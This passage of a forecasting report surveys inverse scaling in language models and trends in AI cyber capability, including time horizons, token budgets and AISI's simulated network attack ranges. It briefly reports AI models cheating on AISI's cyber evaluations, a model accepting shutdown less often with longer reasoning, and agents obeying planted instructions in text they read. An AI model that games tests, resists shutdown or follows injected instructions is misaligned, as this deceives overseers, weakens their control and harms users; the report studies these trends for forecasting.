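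This is good evidence that more training can lower a score under a fixed recipe, but it doesn't show that the decline continues with more compute. Estimated from its parameters and training tokens, the largest Pythia model used about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of PaLM's compute. One of the five tests with declining scores was Hindsight Neglect, where scores recovered with both PaLM and GPT-4.

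### Large models that write too much

Contestants designed the prize tasks to make large models fail, but *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) found the same effect in ordinary benchmarks. Hakim tested 31 models, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with at least 70 billion.

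Small models scored 28 percentage points higher than large models on those problems. Across all 1,485 problems, this lowers the large models' overall score by only about two points, so a forecaster who looked at overall scores would hardly notice it.

Hakim suspected that large models introduce errors by elaborating too much. To test this, Hakim gave the 115 problems again to three smaller and four larger models and instructed them to keep answers within 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading.

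| | Usual prompt | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of smaller models | 84% | 81% |
| Accuracy of larger models | 40% | 67% |
| Gap | 44 points | 15 points |

The larger models overtook the smaller ones on the mathematics and science problems, though there were only 13 mathematics problems and 11 science problems. On BoolQ, a reading test, the gap grew slightly. Forbidding any reasoning narrowed the overall gap further, to 8 points, but both groups were less accurate than when they gave short answers.

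Hakim calls the two-thirds reduction an upper bound, because the larger models in this experiment were partly chosen for their tendency to overthink. The choice of problems probably inflates it too. Hakim selected problems on which large models had failed, and some of those failures must have been bad luck. Any new prompt gives a model another try at those problems, so accuracy would probably have risen somewhat even if brevity did nothing. Testing a reworded prompt with no word limit would have measured this effect. Hakim also didn't test short answers on the other 1,370 problems, where they might make results worse.

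The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that changing the prompt fixes the problem than that excess length causes it. The fix matters more for a dual-use forecast, because a person who badly wants the right answer can try several prompts, and a weakness that disappears when they do offers little protection.

### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning usually helps, but in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which it worsens results. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

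In one task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. When the irrelevant material was Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. With more reasoning, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed about the same on the probability version and improved on the Python version.

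Another task asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, but Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress the longer it reasoned. Showing it several other students' habits and grades largely corrected this.

In these experiments the researchers set the amount of reasoning. They also let models choose how much to reason, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. Accuracy often declined more steeply when the models chose. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the fruit questions fell from 70% to 30% when the prompt contained five distractions, and all the models did worse in their longer answers to logic puzzles.

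Comparing short and long answers gives weaker evidence about compute, however. A model that fails to find a solution keeps writing, so a long answer may result from failure rather than cause it. Results on the same logic puzzles were mixed when the researchers set the budget themselves. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a related pattern in which a model finds the right answer, then abandons it for a longer, incorrect line of reasoning.

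How well a model handles long reasoning seems to depend on its post-training. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between models that can sustain long reasoning and benefit from it on hard problems, and models that do better with short reasoning. If post-training explains the difference, a developer could stop longer reasoning from worsening results in its next model without changing training compute.

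Gema and colleagues saw no decline from longer reasoning on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and very little on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. A forecaster therefore needs separate evidence for the effects of model size and reasoning length.

Longer reasoning is also only one way to spend inference compute. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) separates it from sampling many complete answers and from searching over partial ones, and warns against treating all of them as a single budget. Sampling behaves very differently when someone can check the answers. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p and the check never errs, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

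1 − (1 − p)^n.

The chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds can't fall as n grows. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts is 79%. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) attributes the gains from extra compute to varied attempts and reliable checking, not to the length of the reasoning itself.

Such checks are easier in cyber work than in much of biology, so models that abandon a correct answer after further reasoning could remain a problem for longer in biology. In either field, a user who can choose how long a model reasons can go back to a shorter setting. Raising the maximum reasoning budget therefore never lowers the best achievable result, although a test run only at the maximum may show a decline.

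### Opposite trends from the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a scoring rule can make a smooth improvement look sudden. A scoring rule can also reverse a trend. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had about 30 language models predict quantities such as future measles cases. The models gave a range of possible values with probabilities, and the researchers scored these forecasts in two ways.

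The Brier score applies to a yes-or-no question, such as whether cases will exceed 80. It equals (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up such errors over every possible threshold z:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − I(z))² dz.

F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most z, and I(z) is 1 if the actual value is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better under both rules.

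Suppose the actual number of cases turns out to be 100. One model gives equal chances to 40 and 120, and another gives equal chances to 120 and 1,000.

| Forecast | Brier score for "more than 80" | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or 120 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 120 or 1,000 | 0 | 240 |

The second model assigns 100% probability to cases exceeding 80, so its Brier score is perfect. Its CRPS is twelve times worse because it also assigns substantial probability to 1,000 cases.

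Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models sometimes scored worse at forecasting in a strategy game where quantities such as territory and treasury could grow quickly and then collapse. For the longest forecasts of these quantities, the rank correlation between a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and its forecasting skill was −0.50 under the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The correlation was +0.50 when they derived probabilities for yes-or-no outcomes from the same answers and used the Brier score.

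More capable models detected exponential growth and raised their upper estimates to match it, which made their forecasts much less accurate when the growth stopped. In simulated epidemics, the correlation between model capability and forecast accuracy, measured by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), was −0.62, compared with +0.61 in a control with linear growth and a similar crash.

The effect also appears in real data. For 1,339 measles seasons in American states and territories between 1928 and 1962, more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). The researchers had not selected the seasons for severity. Influenza, which usually rises less steeply, showed no clear relation between capability and accuracy. Within the Llama 3.1 family, both a larger model and more post-training increased errors after a crash, so differences between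 developers can't fully explain the effect.

Telling models in the prompt that a series showed COVID-19 cases in a named country made the correlation positive. Naming the country had no effect on the correlation for hyperinflation series, even though the models correctly answered direct questions about those crises.

This is the strongest recent case of inverse scaling in language models, because it appears in several kinds of real data and the most capable models tested do worst. However, those models scored at most 155 on Epoch AI's index, and the highest score is now 174. The trend is also with general capability, and only the small Llama comparison isolates training compute.

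This finding has little bearing on whether a model can exploit a software flaw, which is closer to a yes-or-no outcome. It matters more to people who ask language models to forecast AI progress, because compute has grown exponentially and may slow towards the end of the decade, and a more capable model may give worse upper estimates for that kind of series.

### Protein language models

In one case from biology, larger protein language models do worse at estimating how a mutation affects a protein. These models learn from amino acid sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text. Researchers usually make the estimates by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the original and mutated versions of the protein. ProteinGym, a public benchmark, compares these estimates with laboratory measurements.

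Early results conflicted. *RITA* (2022) reported better predictions with every increase in size, up to 1.2 billion parameters. In *ProGen2* (2022), average performance peaked at 764 million parameters and fell in the larger models. The conflict may be mostly due to the range of sizes tested, since RITA's largest model was not much larger than the ProGen2 model that performed best.

*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares six models in the ESM2 family, from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, on 154 sets of measurements. The 650-million-parameter model did better on average than the 3-billion and 15-billion models. *Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models* reports the same peak on 94 human proteins, but it uses related models and the same benchmark, so it adds little independent support.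 A wider review, *protein lms* (2026), finds that performance levels off after about 1 billion parameters and declines after 5 billion in several families.

Hou and colleagues traced the decline to a mismatch between what the models learn and what researchers want from them. Larger models are better at predicting natural sequences, so they assign those sequences higher probabilities. When a sequence's probability is very high, the model rates nearly every mutation as harmful and no longer distinguishes the ones that matter. Predictions about mutations were best when the probability was moderate. More data doesn't reliably help either. In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025), performance fluctuated as models were trained on successive years' sequence collections.

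The evidence is solid for this benchmark but doesn't extend to biological models in general. According to *protein lms*, the 6-billion-parameter Ankh3 model is better overall than the 2-billion-parameter one, and larger ProGen3 models usually keep improving after further training on the task. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that the information its models hold about protein structure improves predictably with training compute. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* (2026) disputes the view that models trained only on sequences are inherently limited at predicting the effects of mutations.

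Hou and colleagues also note that the decline doesn't appear for proteins that are rare in the training data, including viral proteins. Treating the overall decline as a safeguard against misuse would therefore be a mistake.

The finding weakens the case for using training compute as a proxy for capability in specialised models. Training a model with 650 million parameters takes about 4% of the compute needed to train one with 15 billion on the same number of tokens. A compute threshold set between the two would cover the larger model, which is worse at this task, and miss the smaller one.

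### Which trends belong in a forecast

None of these studies gives a good estimate of how common inverse scaling is. The contest paid people to find it, Gema and colleagues built tasks to produce it, and Hakim picked problems on which it had occurred. Hakim also cites a broader count from BIG-Bench, which was not built to find inverse scaling, in which 12 of 204 tasks (about 6%) showed it. That count used old models, and some of the declines have since reversed.

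Before a forecaster lets an inverse trend affect a dual-use forecast, it should pass four tests:

- **Scale.** The decline should continue in the largest models available. A trend that stops at 10^23 FLOP can't be assumed to hold at 10^26.
- **Prompt and scoring.** It should survive reasonable changes to both. Otherwise a user may be able to avoid the problem, or the scoring rule may have created it.
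- **Model families.** It should appear in models from several developers, since a decline in only one family may come from that developer's data or post-training.
- **Relevance.** The dual-use task should need the skill in question.

The table applies these tests to the main cases.

| Trend | Continues at large scale | Survives a new prompt or scoring rule | Appears across families | Dual-use task needs the skill |
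|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooking "not" (NeQA) | Doubtful: slight upturn in PaLM | No | Mostly | Only in part |
| Obeying planted instructions | Yes, up to PaLM | Partly: one example makes it U-shaped | Yes | Yes, if an agent reads text from strangers |
| Failing with long answers (Hakim) | Yes, up to 405 billion parameters | Mostly no | Yes | Yes |
| Distraction in long reasoning (Gema and colleagues) | Not tested on the newest models | Partly | Mixed | Yes |
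| Overestimating growth (Merrill and colleagues) | Yes, up to early 2026 models | No: the Brier score reverses it | Yes | Rarely |
| Predicting effects of mutations (Hou and colleagues) | Yes, up to 15 billion parameters | Partly: further training can help | Mostly | For some biological work |

None of these experiments passes every test cleanly. Those on obeying planted instructions come closest, but they date from 2022 and 2023, and developers have since had time to train models against this behavior. With longer reasoning, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being shut down fell from 60% to 47%. That result fails the relevance test because it measures a disposition, while a capability forecast concerns what a model is able to do.

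Researchers draw opposite lessons from these results. McKenzie and colleagues warn against extrapolation because even the direction of a trend in small models may not hold in larger ones. Michaelov and Bergen add that a model can lose a skill during further training while its overall performance improves, so it may later fail a task it once did well. Wei and colleagues emphasise that many declines reversed with more compute or a single example in the prompt. Hakim goes further and attributes large models' failures to the usual prompts, which hide the models' skills.

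Wei and colleagues have the better case on whether the declines last, at least for the contest's tasks. But their results also support the warning about extrapolation. Extending the downward trend on Hindsight Neglect would have badly underestimated larger models, while extending the early upward trend on Prompt Injection would have overestimated them. These reversals justify less certainty in forecasts of individual skills, but there is no good reason to expect slower progress overall.

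Another reason not to lower the overall trend is that when a new model is worse at a dangerous task, the old one usually remains available, especially if its developer published the parameters. An attacker can use whichever model works best, so even lasting inverse scaling would tend to hold the best available performance steady rather than reduce it.

### Adding an inverse trend to the calculation

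When nobody knows whether a particular skill will decline, the forecaster can widen the range. Suppose the best model scores 30% on a cyber test and a regression predicts 50% for its successor, with a 90% interval from 40% to 60%. If the forecaster adds a 6% chance, taken from the BIG-Bench count, that the score will not rise at all, the bottom of the interval drops to 30% or lower. The median falls by less than one point and the top barely moves, so a planner who prepares for the upper end would change nothing.

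If the forecaster knows which subtask is affected, a separate term is better. Take an agent that searches software for flaws, and suppose that defenders have planted misleading instructions in a share s of the programs. Let c be its success rate when it meets no such instructions, and r the share of affected programs on which it ignores them. If the agent always fails when it obeys the instructions, then

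success = c × (1 − s + s × r).

Suppose s is 20% and the trend in cyber skill predicts that c will be 60%. If r is between 30% and 90%, overall success will be between 52% and 59%. The inverse trend affects only r, so lowering c to account for it would make the forecast too low for the 80% of programs that contain no planted instructions.

Keeping r separate also makes the forecast easier to correct. Testers can measure r directly in each new model, and a developer might raise it quickly through post-training with little extra compute. If r reached 100%, the forecast would return to 60% without re-estimating the trend in cyber skill.

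## Repeated tests of released models: the length of cyber tasks

Forecasting how often an agent will succeed at cyber work requires a trend in cyber skill, which testers can measure by giving the same tasks to each new model. Percentage scores are awkward for this because they stop at 100% and are a poor guide to how much work a model could do for an attacker. The time horizon avoids both problems because it measures tasks by how long they take people.

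### How testers measure a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They first timed people with relevant expertise on two existing sets of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and on 66 new, shorter tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate such times without new human trials, reports that METR's analysis included 170 tasks and that the people timed knew the field but had no context for the particular task. Someone who already knew the program would probably have finished sooner.

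METR then ran each model on the tasks and fitted a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

P(success) = σ(β × log₂(h / t)).

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the benchmark formulas. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

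*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) infers from METR's results that the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. If so, β is about 0.69, and the formula reduces to h / (h + t). A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would then complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The last step is to plot the best models' horizons on a logarithmic axis against their release dates and fit a straight line. METR's seven-month doubling time comes from this fit. Kwa and colleagues thought growth might have sped up since 2024, and estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. The choice of success rate hardly affected the doubling time, which was 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%.

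A two-hour horizon describes work that would take a human expert two hours, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out. It does not mean that a model can work unattended for two hours, and the model may need minutes or days to do the same work.

Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks, a larger set than METR's original one. It fitted a flexible curve instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If cyber tasks behave the same way, a trend fitted while the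 best models were moving through the 2 to 30 minute range will overstate how fast they improve afterwards.

### The first cyber estimates

Two studies from the first half of 2025 applied the method to hacking and produced very different estimates. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used five benchmarks and found a 50% horizon of 6 minutes that doubled about every five months. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) estimated a horizon of about one hour, using results from a public hacking contest in March 2025 for which more than 8,000 human teams registered and two teams entered AI agents.

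Much of this tenfold gap probably comes from the human times rather than the models. The contest study measured tasks by the effort of a median participant, who is slower than a top professional, and this makes every horizon longer. Peters gave each model a single attempt and relied heavily on AI assistance to estimate how long people would take. Peters also agreed with a reader that using contest times as an anchor could help explain why these horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

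If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too. The doubling time stays the same, but the forecast date shifts. A tenfold error shifts it by 3.3 doublings, or about 17 months at the pace Peters found.

### The AI Security Institute's series

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models, often before their launch. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) presents its series of cyber time horizons. The series uses AISI's "narrow suite" of self-contained tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The tasks test skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours.

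Each model gets at most 2.5 million tokens per task. This cap keeps results comparable from year to year, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what models can do. AISI mainly reports the 80% horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of that length that resemble those in the suite.

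In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. A doubling time of D months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/D) in a year, so a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes under the first estimate and about 94 minutes under the second.

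| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8× | 45 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 5.0 months | 5.3× | 84 minutes | 7.4 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.9× | 94 minutes | 9.2 hours |
| 4.1 months | 7.6× | 122 minutes | 15.4 hours |

The rows for 5.0 and 4.1 months are the highest and lowest estimates AISI got when it left out one model at a time. So no single model is responsible for the fast trend, but this check can't detect an error that affects all the models. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some recorded successes may not reflect the skill the task was meant to test.

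For comparison, AISI applied its 80% standard to METR's software results and got a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own estimate for cyber tasks. This agreement is reassuring because METR used different tasks and human timings. But the two organisations tested mostly similar models, so the agreement is weaker evidence about what later models will do.

Two models from the spring of 2026 far exceeded both of AISI's trends. Six months of growth from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would give 27 minutes at the slower pace and 39 minutes at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview, released about six months after Sonnet 4.5, completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within the token cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

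By then the suite had saturated. If a model never fails the longest tasks, the data don't show where its success rate would begin to fall, and the upper end of its estimated horizon depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or part of a new, faster one. More runs on the same tasks could not resolve this.

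Forecasters who use METR's data have a similar problem. *The Customer Is the Builder* leaves out any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. This rule is sensible because the estimates become unreliable above that length, but it removes the models that would give the best evidence of an acceleration.

British ministers were already using AISI's numbers. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that the business secretary, Liz Kendall, told companies in an open letter on 15 April 2026 that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, down from eight. AISI's February estimate was 4.7 months, and it described task length on one suite, which is much narrower than "capabilities". The rounding matters too, since a four-month doubling time means eightfold growth in a year instead of 5.9-fold. By the time of the letter, Mythos Preview's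 results suggested that growth was faster than either figure implied.

### The Lyptus Research study

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, published a second cyber series in 2026. It grew out of the work by Peters, who had planned with Jack Payne to fix the main faults of the first series by adding real vulnerabilities in real software, giving the models several attempts at each task, and paying a professional for time estimates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the finished study covers 291 tasks and involved ten professional security experts.

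The 50% horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to roughly three hours in early 2026. Lyptus estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months for the whole period and 5.7 months for models released since 2024. At these rates, the horizon grows 2.3-fold or 4.3-fold in a year, so using the more recent trend nearly doubles the horizon predicted for a year ahead. The trend since 2024 reflects current methods better but is based on fewer models.

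The newest leading models in the study were GPT-5.3 Codex, at 3.1 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 3.2 hours. Both were above the study's two fitted lines, according to a passage quoted in *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026). Opus 4.6 came out in February, two months before Mythos Preview, so progress may have begun to exceed the trend before it became obvious with later models.

The Lyptus figures look much higher than AISI's partly because Lyptus measured horizons at 50% success and AISI at 80%. If the 80% horizon is again a quarter of the 50% horizon, Opus 4.6's 3.2 hours becomes 48 minutes. That would be three times Sonnet 4.5's result in AISI's series, less than five months later.

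### What a larger token budget does

Lyptus gave each model two million tokens per task. When it raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget to ten million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, equal to ten months of progress at the study's recent rate.

Until late 2025, testers had little reason to expect this, because most models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that models released since November could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

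Longer tasks take more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares 78 AISI cyber tasks with 211 METR software tasks and finds the fewest tokens any model used to solve each one. This minimum rose in proportion to human working time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person a minute took thousands of tokens, and an hour-long task took millions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model that fails them may only have run out of tokens.

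For the best models in mid-2026, AISI estimates that raising the cap from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthens the 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 2-hour estimate is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on tasks of eight hours or more. Failures on shorter tasks could lower the estimate, as could the fitting method, which penalises extreme values. The sevenfold ratio is probably more reliable than either estimate.

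The token cap also changes the apparent speed of progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models released over the preceding year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For illustration, that difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months. A doubling time quoted without its token budget is incomplete, because the budget can change the estimate by more than dropping any single model did.

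According to a note on metrics from METR (2026), testers can report a model's score alone if it hardly changes with spending, but the measure has to account for spending if more of it raises the score a lot. Extra spending does raise scores a lot on cyber tasks, but on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suspects that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work.

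The larger budget seems better for forecasting what attackers could do. AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Limiting runs to a twentieth of that budget keeps results comparable, but someone attacking a valuable target would have no reason to stop there. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This falls at first as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, then rises once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

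AISI's averages also do not show that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. The overall horizon has grown despite these declines.

### Simulated network attacks

The narrow suite doesn't test whether a model can combine many skills over a long operation, as a real intruder must. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model starts with some access and must reach a set objective. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, both without active defenders.

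AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Here too, results improved with more tokens, by up to 59% between 10 and 100 million, with no plateau. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps in the scenario The Last Ones. The study estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack, while AISI's later analysis of token budgets puts it at roughly 20. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that difference equals about two and a half months of progress, which shows how imprecise such estimates are without measured human completion times.

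| Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | The Last Ones | 1.7 of 32 steps on average, with 10 million tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | The Last Ones | 9.8 of 32 steps on average, with 10 million tokens |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
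| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never completed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Completed in all 11 uninterrupted attempts |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Completed in all 12 attempts |

The number of completed steps rose from 1.7 to 9.8 in eighteen months. At that rate, completing all 32 would have taken about four more years, but models did it within months. Part of the difference is due to the token budget, which AISI set as high as 100 million on the ranges. Even so, the number of completed steps was a bad quantity to extrapolate in a straight line.

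Cooling Tower shows another weakness in trends based on release dates. When AISI first tested GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on it, neither could solve it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that both got stuck on the ordinary office-network steps and never reached the control system. AISI then received a later version of Mythos Preview, under the same name, which solved it in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could complete nearly all of The Last Ones, and AISI needed a harder test.

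#### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building that harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has much stronger security controls than the earlier ranges, and AISI did not plant a route to the objective. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

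On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, had completed its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on every attempt. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its other ranges.

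A setup error made the test easier in one respect than AISI had intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that the models started with more access to internal systems than planned, though without login credentials. Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching, and the models' safeguards against misuse were off. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do inside a network, but weak evidence of whether they could get into one unnoticed. AISI nevertheless describes the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, because larger budgets, better tools or a human guide could improve on them.

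All-or-nothing scoring also makes progress on such a range look more sudden than it is. Success on Zero Energy went from 0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on challenges grouped by difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63% and 39%. Neither solved any in the top tier. The gain is very large for one generation, but it leaves room for improvement that the Zero Energy results don't measure.

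The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, published a warning on the same day, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). In it, Peter Haigh wrote that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could autonomously compromise some share of British company networks. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. But he cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

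Time horizons and ranges measure what a model does alone, not how much it helps a person. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research on this help with human participants. Novices, and even fairly technical people, could not do some complex tasks with 2025 chatbots. RAND found that publicly available agents had since made those tasks feasible for anyone able to install an agent. RAND also notes that testing only attacks omits the help that defenders get from the same models.

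### A discovery outside the task suites

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a kind of cyber capability that none of these suites measures. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies reported that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms and withheld their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

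The time horizon method could not have assigned a task length to this discovery. Testers set a task's length by timing an expert who completes it or asking one for an estimate, and nobody can time an expert on a problem that no expert has solved. AISI's tasks and ranges test whether a model can break into a particular system, whereas a weakness in a widely used algorithm could affect many systems at once. Mathematics benchmarks might give forecasters better early signs, although no published regression connects them to cryptographic discoveries of this kind.

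The trends also cover only models that testers have received. AISI gets some of these before launch, but a company's strongest internal model may be months ahead of any model in the trend data.

### Trends in calendar time

The lines that METR, AISI and Lyptus fit all have the form

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D),

where h₀ is the horizon at the starting date, t is the time since then and D is the doubling time. Compute does not appear in it. The trend by itself therefore can't tell a forecaster what would happen if compute grew more slowly, or what a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could build.

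Suppose the horizon is 16 minutes and has been doubling every 4.7 months while training compute grew fourfold a year. Compute growth then falls to twofold a year. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress slows along with compute, so the doubling time rises to 9.4 months and the horizon reaches 39 minutes after a year. If the gains came entirely from post-training and tools that need little compute, the horizon would still reach 94 minutes in that year. AISI's series is compatible with both explanations of the gains, because it contains no period in which compute growth is known to have slowed.

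Adding training compute to the regression would help little, even if every developer disclosed it, because compute has increased with release date and a dozen or so leading models are too few to separate their effects.

The case for using calendar time is that a trend by release date includes the effects of all the inputs without anyone having to disclose or estimate them. A model released a year later has usually had more compute, better training methods and better tools. An official who wants to know what attackers may be able to do next year has little need to know which of these was responsible. The best method in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues also started from release date.

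This defence is convincing for a forecast of a year or so, as long as the inputs keep growing at their recent pace. It does not cover a slowdown in compute later in the decade, when a planner would most want to know how far the trend depends on compute. Forecasters who looked only at dates were also surprised in 2026. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI kept raising its forecasts throughout the year and that progress still exceeded them. Because those forecasts were all too low, a forecast made now should leave more room above the fitted line than below it.

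Testers can already measure the effect of inference compute by changing the token budget while keeping the model the same. In the Lyptus study, five times the tokens lengthened one model's horizon 3.4-fold, or about 69% per doubling of the budget. In AISI's study, twenty times the tokens lengthened the frontier horizon sevenfold, or about 57% per doubling. If the price of tokens halved, an attacker with a fixed amount of money could expect the same model's horizon to lengthen by roughly these percentages, at least within the range of budgets tested.

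An equivalent figure for training compute would require a controlled series of models strong enough to complete cyber tasks. The public Delphi models are far too weak, but leading developers could train such a series without disclosing how much compute their commercial models used.

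## Trials and expert forecasts of biological misuse

A cyber test can include the whole job because a model can attack software directly. In biology, somebody has to do the work by hand, so tests of a language model measure the advice it gives. Researchers need trials with people to measure uplift, meaning how much that advice helps. They express uplift in percentage points or as a ratio. If 10% of people complete a task with a model and 5% complete it without one, uplift is five percentage points, or twofold.

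### Models that outscore experts

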